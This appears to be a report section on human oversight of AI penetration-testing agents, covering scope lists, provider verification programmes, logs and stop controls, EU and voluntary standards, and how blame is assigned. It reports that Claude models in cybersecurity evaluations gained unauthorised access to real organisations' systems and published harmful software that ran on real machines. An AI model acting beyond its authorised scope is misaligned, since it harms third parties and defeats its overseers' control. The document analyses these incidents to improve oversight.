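The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' tools, so the 12 hours may cover only the route that worked. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules, and the public accounts don't identify the rule that Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke.

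The owner writes the scope of a disclosure programme once for all participants, and each researcher decides whether a particular system falls within it. In a commissioned test, the two sides can settle doubtful cases beforehand. Determining what is in scope is more urgent with agents because they follow connections quickly, and a connection can lead from one owner's systems to another's without any visible sign.

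Suppose the customer portal in A passes support requests to a service that a supplier hosts, and a file in B contains a login for that service. The exclude list names only D, so the agent could treat the supplier's service as permitted. Using a list of permitted systems instead avoids this only if the company knows which of its services belong to others, and its records may be incomplete.

### Checks by the model's provider

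The companies that supply the strongest models also control who may use them for offensive security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers: one for defensive work such as incident response, one for authorised penetration tests, and one for tests of critical systems such as power grids. Approved users face fewer of the safeguards that would otherwise block such work.

Only organisations can apply for the penetration-testing tier. They verify their identity and declare that they carry out background checks and control outbound network traffic. An in-house team also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify by showing its professional standing, for example through accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or under CHECK, a UK government scheme. Accreditors assess a firm and its people, so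 accreditation is weak evidence about an agent the firm has just started using.

The firm in the four-network example would need a second approval from Anthropic, because membership covers only work on an organisation's own systems. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. The programme normally requires data retention, so the firm should tell its client that the model provider may hold data from the test.

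These checks establish who the user is and what kind of work they do, but not whether a particular connection is in scope, because the application doesn't include the exclude list for every later test. Approval also removes some obstacles that might have stopped an agent from overreaching, so the firm's own limits matter more. Every tier still bans some uses, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

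OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, limits requests to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI's measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts after it found a fault in its verification process, and asked the users to apply again.

### Logs, stop controls and independent checks

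A log lets people reconstruct a run, but only if somebody reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, so their transcripts had existed for up to three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

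Anthropic was slow to notice the problem, but it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. AISI's incident that same month also went unnoticed for some time and was then stopped quickly.

The same delay matters on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent in the four-network test makes a call every 30 seconds, and a tester checks the log every ten minutes and needs one minute to stop the run. After a forbidden connection, the agent makes about 12 more calls on average and at most 22. An automatic alarm on traffic to D would remove most of the delay, but a rule that can recognise that traffic could block it instead. Alarms are more useful for signs that a person needs to interpret, such as the customer portal responding more slowly.

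Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. A long scan that the agent started on a machine in B may continue after the harness shuts down. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported, a model published harmful software on a public registry. Ending the model's run would not have removed the software, which ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour until the registry's own security systems removed it.

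NIST recommended that human testers log the time, command and target. The log of an agent's test should also identify the model and the version of the scope in force, and preserve what the approver saw when approving a request. Somma and colleagues point out that analysts often can't tell from logs and improvised summaries why an agent acted. Their system links each task and its outcome to a machine in a graph of the network. That helps an auditor follow the attack, but a language model writes the entries, so the firm still has to keep the raw output somewhere the agent can't change it.

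A log also can't prove that a reported weakness is real. Someone has to reproduce the finding, preferably a person who doesn't benefit from a long list of findings. The staff who review a managed service's reports work for the firm selling the test, so their review is useful but not independent. Outsiders can check conduct as well as findings. After the July incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for an independent review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

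### What is compulsory in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could satisfy it if that person can intervene in practice.

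Most penetration-testing agents probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include security testing. The list does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but under a recital to the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. An agent could still count as high-risk if it also performs a safety function at a power company, or if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate staff. Somma and colleagues present their testing system as maintaining the traceability and oversight that the Act requires, and both may be good design even where the requirement doesn't apply.

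The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone running a high-risk agent needs to check the amended timetable.

Financial firms have more specific duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some of them to undergo penetration tests on live systems, normally at least every three years. The supervising authority validates the scope. If the test includes a supplier's systems, the firm must secure the supplier's participation and remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation. The regulation thus directly covers the kind of boundary at issue between Cathedral and Anthropic.

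The contract terms for OpenAI's programme also make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials and require it to report suspected misuse immediately. If use that breaks the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms settle who pays between OpenAI and the customer, but not who was at fault inside the customer's organisation.

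### What is advice

Official guidance in the US and UK is largely voluntary. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for oversight and have a way to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The UK's 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI calls for human oversight and for logs of what systems and users do. Both cover AI systems in general, so a testing firm has to work out how they apply to an agent with shell access and a list of targets.

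The most directly relevant document is the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. It is still at version 0.1.0 but contains 173 requirements in eight domains. Of these, 26 cover scope enforcement, 20 cover safety controls such as kill switches and rollback, and 19 cover human oversight.

The first requirement in OWASP's list is to specify and validate the rules of engagement. Others concern private network addresses, which many companies reuse for different machines, and wildcards in domain names. A wildcard that authorises every name under the company's web address could include a service hosted by a supplier. OWASP labels these requirements "MUST", but they bind only firms that adopt the standard or agree by contract to follow it.

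A firm could meet every OWASP requirement and still produce a poor test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore has a separate standard, APAS, for deciding when an auditor or customer can rely on the results. It measures how much of the target a test covered against an independent baseline rather than against what the agent itself discovered. In separate advice to buyers, the Alliance recommends an emergency stop, human approval for high-risk steps, and contracts and insurance that explicitly cover the agent's autonomous actions.

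### Does a named approver settle responsibility?

Recording who approved each risky action gives approvers a reason to read the request, because their name will be in the log. After an accident, the client knows whom to ask, and the firm can't simply blame the model. If no name is recorded, everyone involved can assume that somebody else was checking.

Anthropic applies this principle by requiring a testing firm to name the company officer who signs off on a managed service. That officer can presumably hire more reviewers, change the tools or turn down a client, whereas the tester at call 15 can only approve or reject an exploit.

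The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) why this difference matters. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its designers. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both, the public account focused more on the operators' errors than on the automation that shaped what they could see and do.

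An approval log can have the same effect. If the hidden restart at call 15 takes down the portal, the log records the name of the tester who approved it, but not the names of the developer who designed the screen or the manager who gave one person 200 requests to answer. When most people make the same mistake, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the cause is more likely to be how their work is organised than individual carelessness.

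Elish's argument doesn't excuse every approver. If the screen shows that a server is in D and off limits, and a rested tester approves the connection anyway, the tester deserves much of the blame. The AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority has to include the freedom to refuse without being punished for delaying the test.

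Responsibility is easier to assign fairly by asking who could have prevented each failure:

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The exclude list omitted a backup of the payroll database in B | The company staff who wrote the list |
| A faulty firewall rule left D reachable | The engineer who set up and tested the rule |
| The approval screen didn't show that a script would restart the portal | The developers of the harness |
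| The tester was answering the 150th request of the day | The manager who set the workload |
| The screen marked the target as out of scope and the tester approved it | The tester |

Several rows can apply to the same accident. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report by more than 100 contributors, likewise find that developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents' risks. The risk of sharing it is that nobody may be responsible for any particular decision. A firm can avoid this by naming a person for each one before the run: who confirmed the scope with the client, who tested the firewall, who can stop the agent at any hour, and who decides how many requests a tester has to answer.
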